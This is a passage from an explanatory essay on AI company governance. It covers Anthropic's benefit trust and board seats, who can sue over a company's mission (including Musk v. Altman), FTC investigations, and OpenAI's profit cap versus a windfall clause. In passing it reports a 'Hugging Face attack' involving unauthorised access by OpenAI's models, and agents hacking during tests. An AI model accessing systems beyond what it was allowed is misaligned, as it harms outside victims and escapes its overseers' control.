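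Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them, so a director chosen by the trust might support a release that the trustees oppose, and one chosen by the founders might vote against it. The founders also cannot fill the seventh seat without a nomination from the trust. Since neither side can choose a majority alone, both have a reason to settle on a nominee acceptable to both.

That is a reasonable way to share power, but it leaves the trust with less than before. Under the certificate that loops examined in October 2026, the trust elected four of the seven directors, and loops mentions no need for anyone's consent. An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trustees' choices. If it didn't, the listing made the trust's majority depend on the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

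Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's supposed majority therefore lets a founder help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

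### What the trust can do about a release

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees believed that a new model was dangerous, they could advise the company's leaders and directors to hold it back. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace some of them and hope that the new board would act in time.

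Stavros Gadinis, the law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of replacing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". That is true, because the trust can fill or empty only three seats on its own. Finding a replacement and explaining the problem to that person also takes time, and a release might be only days away.

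Bilanz reports that the trust can also block important decisions. The powers Anthropic has described in public are weaker, though the trust may have a veto that Anthropic has not described. The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and changing who owns most of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object, but does not let them stop the action themselves.

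In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues and extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. It never presented the trust as a body for approving releases. Choosing directors suits the trustees' role because a director who takes safety seriously can ask for evidence at every meeting, and managers who expect this may prepare better evidence. But the same method has to work in an emergency, and a sudden confrontation at OpenAI in 2023 went badly even though the directors had full legal control.

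### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not say how large a majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier version of the certificate that likely contains the answer, though the essay's author was not certain that Anthropic was referring to this rule. Under the rule, a change could pass with 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's own stock. It could also pass with separate approval from the founders' voting stock, at least half of the shares sold in the first large funding round, and at least 75% of the votes of later investors.

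*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required approval from at least 75% of the board before shareholders could rewrite its clauses on the trust. On a board of seven, that would be six votes, so any two directors could have blocked the change. But the trust has its own unpublished agreement, which could offer another way to end it. In the certificate from shortly before the listing, loops found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in that agreement.

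The power to end the trust seems to still exist after the listing, in a different form. All seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree to dissolve the trust, according to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The effect of this rule depends on which shares count toward the shareholders' majority. The founders already have 50.1% of the general vote, so if their special share counts, seven founders who agree can end the trust on their own. If only Class A shares count, the founders, who own about 10% of the company, would need other shareholders' support. Other employees also hold a sizeable stake, but the two groups together would probably still need votes from outside investors.

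On either count, the listing moved power from investors to founders. Under the 85% route, a single founder might not have been able to stop a large enough group of investors from ending the trust. Now investors cannot end it while even one founder wants to keep it. That protects the trust well against shareholders who want faster profits, but less well against the founders. If the 85% rule still applied and the founders' special share counted, the founders would need about 70% of the ordinary shareholders' votes as well as their own to end it. They now need at most a simple majority, and possibly no outside votes.

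Jesse Fried approves of a power to end the trust. In the interview with Gioino, given before the new rule became public, Fried said that guardians who can lose their positions "can't go too far". Trustees could push the company in a safer direction but would back off if investors strongly objected. On this view, the power makes the arrangement workable because it prevents the sort of damage Fried sees in the histories of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried accepts that nobody has tested the power yet.

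Critics on LessWrong expected the same behaviour but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued in 2024 that investors might never have to use their power, because the threat alone could stop trustees from doing anything investors disliked. Such a trust would be powerless in the cases that matter, since its purpose is to resist people with a great deal of money at stake. They also thought it telling that Anthropic referred to "supermajorities" without publishing the percentages.

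Whether moderation is good depends on which mistake one expects trustees to make. Fried's concern is sensible for an ordinary disagreement, such as whether a product fits the mission. But Anthropic created the trust with extreme events in mind, and holding back a major model for a year would be expensive enough to make almost any investor object. If trustees back off then, the trust fails at its purpose. The critics' argument is stronger for those cases, though they were writing about investors, who can no longer act alone.

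The founders are now the people whom trustees have most reason to fear. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests could lead founders and employees to "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. All the founders would have to agree to dissolve the trust, and they built it themselves, so a minor quarrel is unlikely to lead that far. They also have an easier option, since the nominating committee can refuse the trust its fourth director. A single founder who sided with the trustees could prevent dissolution but might not be able to get that director appointed.

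### What the trustees have done

The trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. It put Jay Kreps, a software executive, on the board in 2024 and later added Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's choices now made up a majority of the board, Financial Express reports. Loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official, because no other group of shareholders had a seat to fill.

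The trustees were slow to use their power. Press reports in 2024 said the trust would gain its third of five seats that November, but its appointees did not become a majority until almost a year and a half later. The majority lasted only a few weeks because Kreps resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not filled the seat in early October, and the board that Financial Express listed before the share sale had six members, three of them chosen by the trust. A committee's refusal could leave the trust with half of the occupied seats in future, but in this case the trustees went months without a fourth director even though they apparently needed nobody's consent to appoint one.

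The trust's choice of people is easier to defend. Liddell and Narasimhan are the members of the board's new safety and risk committee, according to The Standard, so the trust's appointees have a formal role in its main concern. Both have experience of large organisations, and companies in Narasimhan's industry have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. But neither is a specialist in how AI systems fail, and Anthropic has not shown that the committee alone can stop a release.

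No public record shows the trustees removing a director, opposing a release or objecting when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. They may have influenced decisions in private, since advising the company's leaders is part of their job. A trust that never dismisses anyone could be working well, or its trustees could be avoiding conflict. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what advice the trustees gave and whether the company followed it.

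They would also need the trust agreement and the voting agreement, neither of which was public in October 2026. The trust agreement should show how the trust can be dissolved and whether further rules restrict the choice of trustees, while the voting agreement may oblige the trust to appoint certain directors. Loops suggested that Anthropic might publish both during the listing, but accounts of the prospectus rely on the company's summary of the trust's powers.

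Anthropic could publish the two agreements without revealing anything about its models or customers. It told investors that the trust makes sure the company balances profit and mission appropriately, but investors cannot judge that claim without knowing how easily the founders could remove the trustees' power. The trust does not have to file any public reports, while OpenAI has to report on its mission every year. The trustees could also publish a yearly account of the advice they gave, leaving out confidential details.

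## Who can take a company to court over its mission

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but hardly anyone can sue the company for failing to do so. A court hears a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. A customer injured by a product has standing to sue over the injury. Someone who merely belongs to the group a charity serves generally lacks standing, because charities could otherwise be sued by anyone who disliked their decisions.

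A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. The attorney general, the trustees, the donor who created the trust and anyone else with a special interest in it can enforce it, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. These rules matter for OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so only shareholders and public authorities have much chance of suing it over its mission.

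### Attorneys general, directors and donors

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then let trustees sue as well, partly because leaving enforcement to one public official had not worked well.

An attorney general still has the strongest position. The office can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction without showing that it has suffered a loss. It would have to prove that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their purpose or that OpenAI had broken the restructuring agreements. But nobody can force it to sue. Musk's lawyers tried to bring in California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a fellow plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, they listed him as a defendant, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).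 Bonta may have had good reasons to stay out, since the suit came from a competitor of OpenAI and his office could act on its own.

The nonprofit's directors see far more of the company than any outsider, and they could ask a court to stop their colleagues from abandoning the mission. But most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would be challenging a company they help run. People who have left the board are in a weaker position. Judge Gonzalez Rogers noted that Musk had not been affiliated with OpenAI for years, so any standing he had would need to come from an interest in its assets.

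A donor has to show that the gift created a trust, which requires an intention to create one, some property and a charitable purpose. This is easiest to show when the gift has written conditions. In one California case that Gonzalez Rogers cited, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at UCLA, on written terms that sent the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA never hired a qualified person, and the court let the foundation sue. Musk had no comparable document and relied on emails and conversations.

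### Musk v. Altman

According to the January 2026 order, Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space. Some earlier reports gave higher figures, such as $45 million in Fortune (2025).

Musk sued in August 2024, and by November the complaint contained 26 claims, two of which reached the jury. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust, arguing that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman broke both conditions. He also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and Brockman had profited from the breach. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

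In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her calling it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. But she agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", as Local News Matters reported, and offered a fast trial on that claim.

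OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. It argued partly that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the money once a donor has paid it in. She rejected this in January 2026 and found enough evidence for a trial. In her order, she quoted notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk that they would keep the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) The ruling helps future donors who lack a written gift agreement, but as a trial judge's decision, it does not bind other courts.

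Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). The nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony, but the judge could accept or reject their advisory verdict. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when the other founders refused, and sued only after starting a rival company. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also argued that the gifts were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them long ago.

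The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he sued in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

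Some facts in the court record counted against that argument. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", almost a year before the earlier cut-off. But Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap, or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

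On May 18, 2026, the jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims came too late. The verdict interrupted an expert witness who was testifying about damages, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge accepted the finding that day. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

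Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its mission. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip that question once they found that Musk had filed his claims too late. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "a substantive one" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". The jury did reject Musk's account of the timing but made no finding about a trust, a breach or anyone's enrichment.

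The time limit is a particular problem when a company changes gradually, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, since the nonprofit still controlled everything and investors' returns were capped. By the time the harm was easier to show, the time limit for Musk to sue had passed.

Law professors Murray and Andhov conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk asked the court to send up to $150 billion to charity, remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. None of the money would have gone to Musk, but his company xAI would have gained from the damage to a competitor. A donor without a competing business would have looked more sincere, but would have had much less reason to pay for years of litigation.

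### The appeal

Musk does not seem to have filed an appeal by early December, although he promised one on the day of the verdict and some headlines treated it as already under way. A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the judge has decided every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still open. On May 19 Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would allow an immediate appeal. Months later the judge had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. The judge does not seem to have entered it by early December either. xAI has an appeal against OpenAI before the same appeals court, but that case is about trade secrets.

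If Musk appeals, the judges will probably consider only the question of when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed, as Murray and Andhov expect. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the finding on this would be hard to overturn because it is a question of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, another trial would have to decide whether OpenAI broke a promise.

Musk and OpenAI, who are competitors, could also settle their dispute over OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity in confidential talks. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for the antitrust claims and for all claims without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). Those appear to include the charity claims until she enters a separate judgment.

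### Shareholders and people who buy shares

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors who fail in their balancing duty. The Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so shareholders need 2% of the company to sue over its mission, or about $17 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Brockman's $30 billion stake would qualify on its own, while nearly all employees would fall far short. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it much easier for ordinary people who care about its mission to go to court over it, because $2 million in shares is now enough. At $99 a share, that is about 20,000 shares, and 200 people with $10,000 each could reach it together.

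Plaintiffs would still probably lose, because directors face a lenient test. Even if plaintiffs won, the directors would rarely have to pay. Delaware lets a company exempt them from damages for carelessness. Under the Delaware Code, a director's failure to balance the mission against other interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Plaintiffs are more likely to win a court order to reconsider a decision than to win money.

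An investor who wants more profit can bring the same kind of suit. A hedge fund with $2 million in Anthropic shares could claim that the board gave up too much profit by delaying a model. The lenient test would help the directors in that case too. Far more investors are likely to want higher returns than more caution, so the test may protect the mission more often than it harms it.

People who buy or sell listed shares can also sue over misleading statements, as investors did over Musk's purchase of Twitter. In May 2022 Musk posted that the purchase was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. A jury found in March 2026 that this post and a later one had misled investors. In July the judge set aside the finding on the later post because the investors had not shown that it caused their losses, according to *Judge Mostly Upholds Verdict Against Musk In Stock-Price Manipulation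 Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The shareholders' lawyer estimates that Musk could owe $2.6 billion. *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (International Business Times) reports that Musk asked an appeals court in November to overturn the rest of the verdict.

An AI company could face a similar claim if it falsely told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly and its share price fell when the truth came out. That threat gives managers a reason to be accurate. But any damages would go to the investors and cover only the losses that the false statement caused. If a company broke a safety promise and its shares went up, investors would have no loss to claim, however much danger it had created for everyone else.

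### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices without being a shareholder or donor. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News. They run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

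An earlier inquiry into ChatGPT helps explain the agency's interest in marketing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* says the FTC sought OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities, its disclosures about their risks, and any research on how consumers understood them. With those and the company's internal records, investigators can compare what OpenAI told people, how people understood it, and what was true.

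Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. If internal records show that the developer skipped the tests for one model, it made a false statement to anyone who chose the product partly for its safety. If the developer had written only that it "may" test its models, the FTC would have little basis for a case. A mission to benefit humanity is even vaguer, and no single release would prove it false.

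Promises about the future are harder to challenge. If Anthropic meant to keep its 2023 commitment to pause when it made it, the commitment was not deceptive, and Anthropic announced when it later changed its mind. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it leaves a promise on its website after privately deciding not to keep it. OpenAI still publishes its stop-and-assist clause, and there is no public evidence that its managers have decided to ignore it. Any such evidence would be in internal records. Even with that evidence, the FTC would have to show that the clause mattered to consumers, which would be difficult because few people are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because OpenAI might one day stop competing.

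Deception law therefore works best on claims about what a company is doing now. It can require a company to describe its safety work honestly, but the company can also comply by openly abandoning a promise.

### Whether companies will promise less

The companies that say the most about safety face the most legal risk, because they make more promises they could be sued for breaking. Lawyers who see this will tell their clients to replace "will" with "may" in their commitments. OpenAI's enforceable safety framework is already less strict than its voluntary one.

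A precise promise is useful even when no court can enforce it. Staff can cite it in internal arguments, and journalists can ask why the company has departed from it. If Anthropic had never published its commitment to pause, few people outside the company would have noticed when it became less willing to pause.

But companies still need promises to recruit researchers and reassure customers. A sensible compromise would hold companies strictly to statements about what they have already done, such as which tests they ran. It would let them withdraw promises about the future if they give public notice, except for promises that others relied on in a settlement. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same basic safety information would remove the advantage of saying less.

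### What public enforcers need

Attorneys general and the FTC can avoid many of the problems private plaintiffs face, but they choose their own cases. Bonta stayed out of Musk's case, accepted OpenAI's restructuring and later sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. Each decision may have been right at the time, but OpenAI's legal risk depended heavily on one elected official's judgment, and a successor could view the same agreement differently.

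The FTC also has divided incentives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But he also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. He could act against misleading claims about a product without wanting to slow its development.

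Investigators also need enough people who understand the technology to interpret what a company hands over. States can share this work. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of its users. California can charge the Foundation for experts on major transactions, but not on ordinary safety incidents.

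Information is probably the hardest thing to get, because an investigator has to know roughly what happened before asking for the right records. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) to OpenAI defines the Hugging Face attack by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report. It specifies the date of each version, which is sensible because a company can edit its account. It also covers any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that month, so that OpenAI cannot limit its answers to events it has already disclosed.

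Alabama could start from those two public accounts because the attack's outside victim had investigated and published its findings. If managers overruled a safety team and nothing went wrong, there might be no outside victim to publish a report. An attorney general would probably learn of it only from an employee or from records that the company had to hand over without being asked.

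## What AI companies have promised to give away

Courts can do little with a mission such as benefiting all of humanity, partly because it doesn't specify an amount. A promise to give away money can be more exact. In 2019 OpenAI set a limit on investors' returns and promised its nonprofit everything above it, so the nonprofit's share would have grown as the company became richer. OpenAI dropped this formula in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer mostly a fixed percentage of their stock, and OpenAI also argues that cheap AI will itself spread the gains.

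### The profit cap

When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary, it capped how much each investor could receive. According to OpenAI, first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. If someone invested $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The University of Michigan invested $20 million and expects a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, which is 100 times its investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

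OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. By 2021 Sam Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft's cap seems to have been about seven times its investment. In planning documents from early 2023, which came out during Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

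In 2023 the press reported that the limits on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI did not acknowledge at the time. The reports were probably right, because a Microsoft memo in the trial evidence contains the same yearly increase, according to The Next Web. At that rate, a limit of $92 billion would reach about $570 billion in ten years. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly than the limits, the nonprofit's share would shrink and could disappear.

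### A fixed stake instead

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limits, as its newer investors had wanted, and gave everyone ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and the warrant for more shares.

Some invented round numbers show how the two rules differ. Suppose the limits for all investors and employees total $740 billion and the Foundation keeps its full 26%.

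| Value of the company (invented) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.26 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until the company is worth more than $740 billion, and then it gets every dollar above that. The stake gives it 26% of the company's value, however much the company is worth.

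Which rule is better for the public depends on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously valuable. If $500 billion and $5 trillion were the only possible outcomes, the cap would be worth more on average than a stake once the chance of $5 trillion exceeded about 4%. But a stake lets the Foundation begin spending much sooner, which Not For Private Gain counts as a benefit even though it opposes the restructuring.

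The example leaves out the warrant, which would add to the Foundation's total at the top of the range. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and the Foundation receives more shares the higher the price is after 15 years. A tenfold rise in the share price from October 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites a report that at $5 trillion the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". Even an extra $900 billion would bring the Foundation's total in the example to only $2.2 trillion, about half of what the cap would give.

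The yearly increase in the limits matters at least as much, and it favours the stake. If the $740 billion rose by 20% a year, it would reach about $5.5 trillion after eleven years, and a company worth $5 trillion would then owe the nonprofit nothing. New investors would also have had their own limits. However, new share sales shrink the Foundation's percentage, and the funding round of March 2026 probably cut it to about 22.3%. The example also ignores the nonprofit's direct claim of about 2% under the old structure, and assumes that OpenAI would reach the same value under either structure, although investors might have put in less money under a cap.

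Critics thought the Foundation had sold too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with over half of the shares, Transformer reported. Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value an OpenAI that has built AGI at $30.9 trillion, and says the overwhelming majority would have gone to the nonprofit under the old caps. That is plausible if OpenAI built AGI quickly, before the caps had grown much. The Foundation probably gained from the exchange if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary technology company, but lost a great deal if OpenAI builds AGI within a few years and earns trillions, which is the possibility OpenAI had created the cap for.

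### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI helped fund the research, but no large AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

The proposal compares a company's yearly profits before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the obligation keeps pace with economic growth. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the proposal's rates as an illustration.

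| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that bracket to give away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. Suppose a company made $5 trillion in profit in 2060 and world output that year were $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total would be about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company in the second bracket, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, and none in history that had reached the third.

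This promise costs a company little as long as it is unlikely to have to pay. In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) assumed a hypothetical company had a 1% chance by 2060 of earning profits large enough to trigger the promise, and they put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. Their stated inputs seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion. A big company could afford either sum, since the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away about $414 million in cash, also in 2010 dollars.

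The low expected cost also supports the legal argument for the promise. Directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what directors could know when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5 billion from them, but that does not make the original grant excessive.

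By the same reasoning, the best time to sign may have passed. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost of signing rises tenfold. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that a company with a clear prospect of such profits would be less willing to sign, and in 2026 investors are buying shares in AI companies on the assumption that those profits are coming.

A company that did sign would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It might move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits worldwide. It might pay everything out to shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only from what is left after a company's debts, and a binding donation would be one of those debts. Or it might sell its AI to a company that had not signed. The sale price would then count as profit, so shareholders would lose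 money if the technology sold for less than it was worth to the seller.

These answers are good for a company already earning a windfall, but weaker for one that transfers its most promising technology years earlier, when it owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every gap.

Profits may also be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, although it had just reported a quarterly loss. A clause based on profits would have collected nothing, even though shareholders had become very rich. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using market value instead, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders. The company might then have to pay in a year without profits, but it could pay in shares.

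Investors might also prefer a rival that has not signed a pledge to donate, which would put the more public-spirited company at a disadvantage. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company donate shares instead of cash and sell new investors stock that has a claim on profits before the donated shares do. But a company that kept issuing such stock could leave the recipients with very little.

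If all the leading companies signed, this problem would mostly go away, and the clause might make them more careful. A company that has to give away much of its profit has less reason to neglect safety to get ahead of its rivals. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study the clause as a way to relieve the pressure to release AI before it is safe. They point out that each company would need a reason to join and would have to believe that its rivals intended to pay.

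Enforcement is the hardest problem, because any company that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the recipients in court or pressure judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive such a concentration of wealth.

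Much would depend on which organisation receives the money, because it would be the other party to the contract and could always agree with the company to weaken it. A charity run by the company's friends might do so. O'Keefe and colleagues want the recipients to spend effectively, answer to others for their decisions and have public legitimacy. They list ways to achieve this, such as electing some of the people in charge or letting individuals sue over mismanagement. They would also allow companies some influence over the spending so that they are willing to sign. That influence is in tension with public legitimacy, and they leave the choice between the two to later negotiation.

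The windfall clause's proposers agree that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. But a clause needs no political majority and could send money across borders, which national taxes rarely do. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way if taxes prove insufficient.

### What the companies have given so far

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its latest tax filing, which made the news in December 2026, lists about $167 billion: $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. These values are from the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 22.3% stake alone would be worth about $190 billion.

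The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly from a low base. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million when OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019, and in 2024 it made $7.6 million in grants, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion for the year, for areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

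By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation seems to be keeping this pledge. Its larger commitment of $25 billion, which Taylor announced in October 2025, has no deadline and would take 25 years to meet at $1 billion a year.

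Not For Private Gain finds this slow. A private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and it has reasons to start gradually. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and nearly all its wealth is in shares that have no public market yet. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's leaders believe that, money to prepare society for AGI is more useful now than in twenty years.

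The nine directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards can also decide how the Foundation spends its money. In 2025 a temporary commission, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, advised OpenAI to consult communities widely, but its advice was not binding.

A grant from June 2026 shows why the overlap matters. The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain says that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid too, the grant saved the company money and gave the public nothing extra.

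Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and its seven founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News. At the offer price in November 2026, the company's pledge was worth around $75 billion. The founders' stake was worth nearly $150 billion, which put their pledge at around $120 billion. Together, the pledges were worth slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the March valuation. But the founders' pledge is personal, so what the public gets from it depends on when they give and which causes they choose. A member of the public who sued over the pledge would probably face the same problem of standing as someone suing over a company's mission.

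These gifts are small relative to the number of people the charters promise to benefit. Divided equally among everyone alive, $167 billion would be a one-time payment of about $20 each. Invested at a 5% return, it would pay each person about $1 a year. Even the $488 billion from the windfall example would come to about $50 a year for each of ten billion people. Dividing the money equally would be a poor use of it, because a new treatment that anyone can use may be worth far more than $20 to each patient. Philanthropy on this scale can pay for a lot of research, but it could not replace people's wages.

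### Cheap access as a way of sharing

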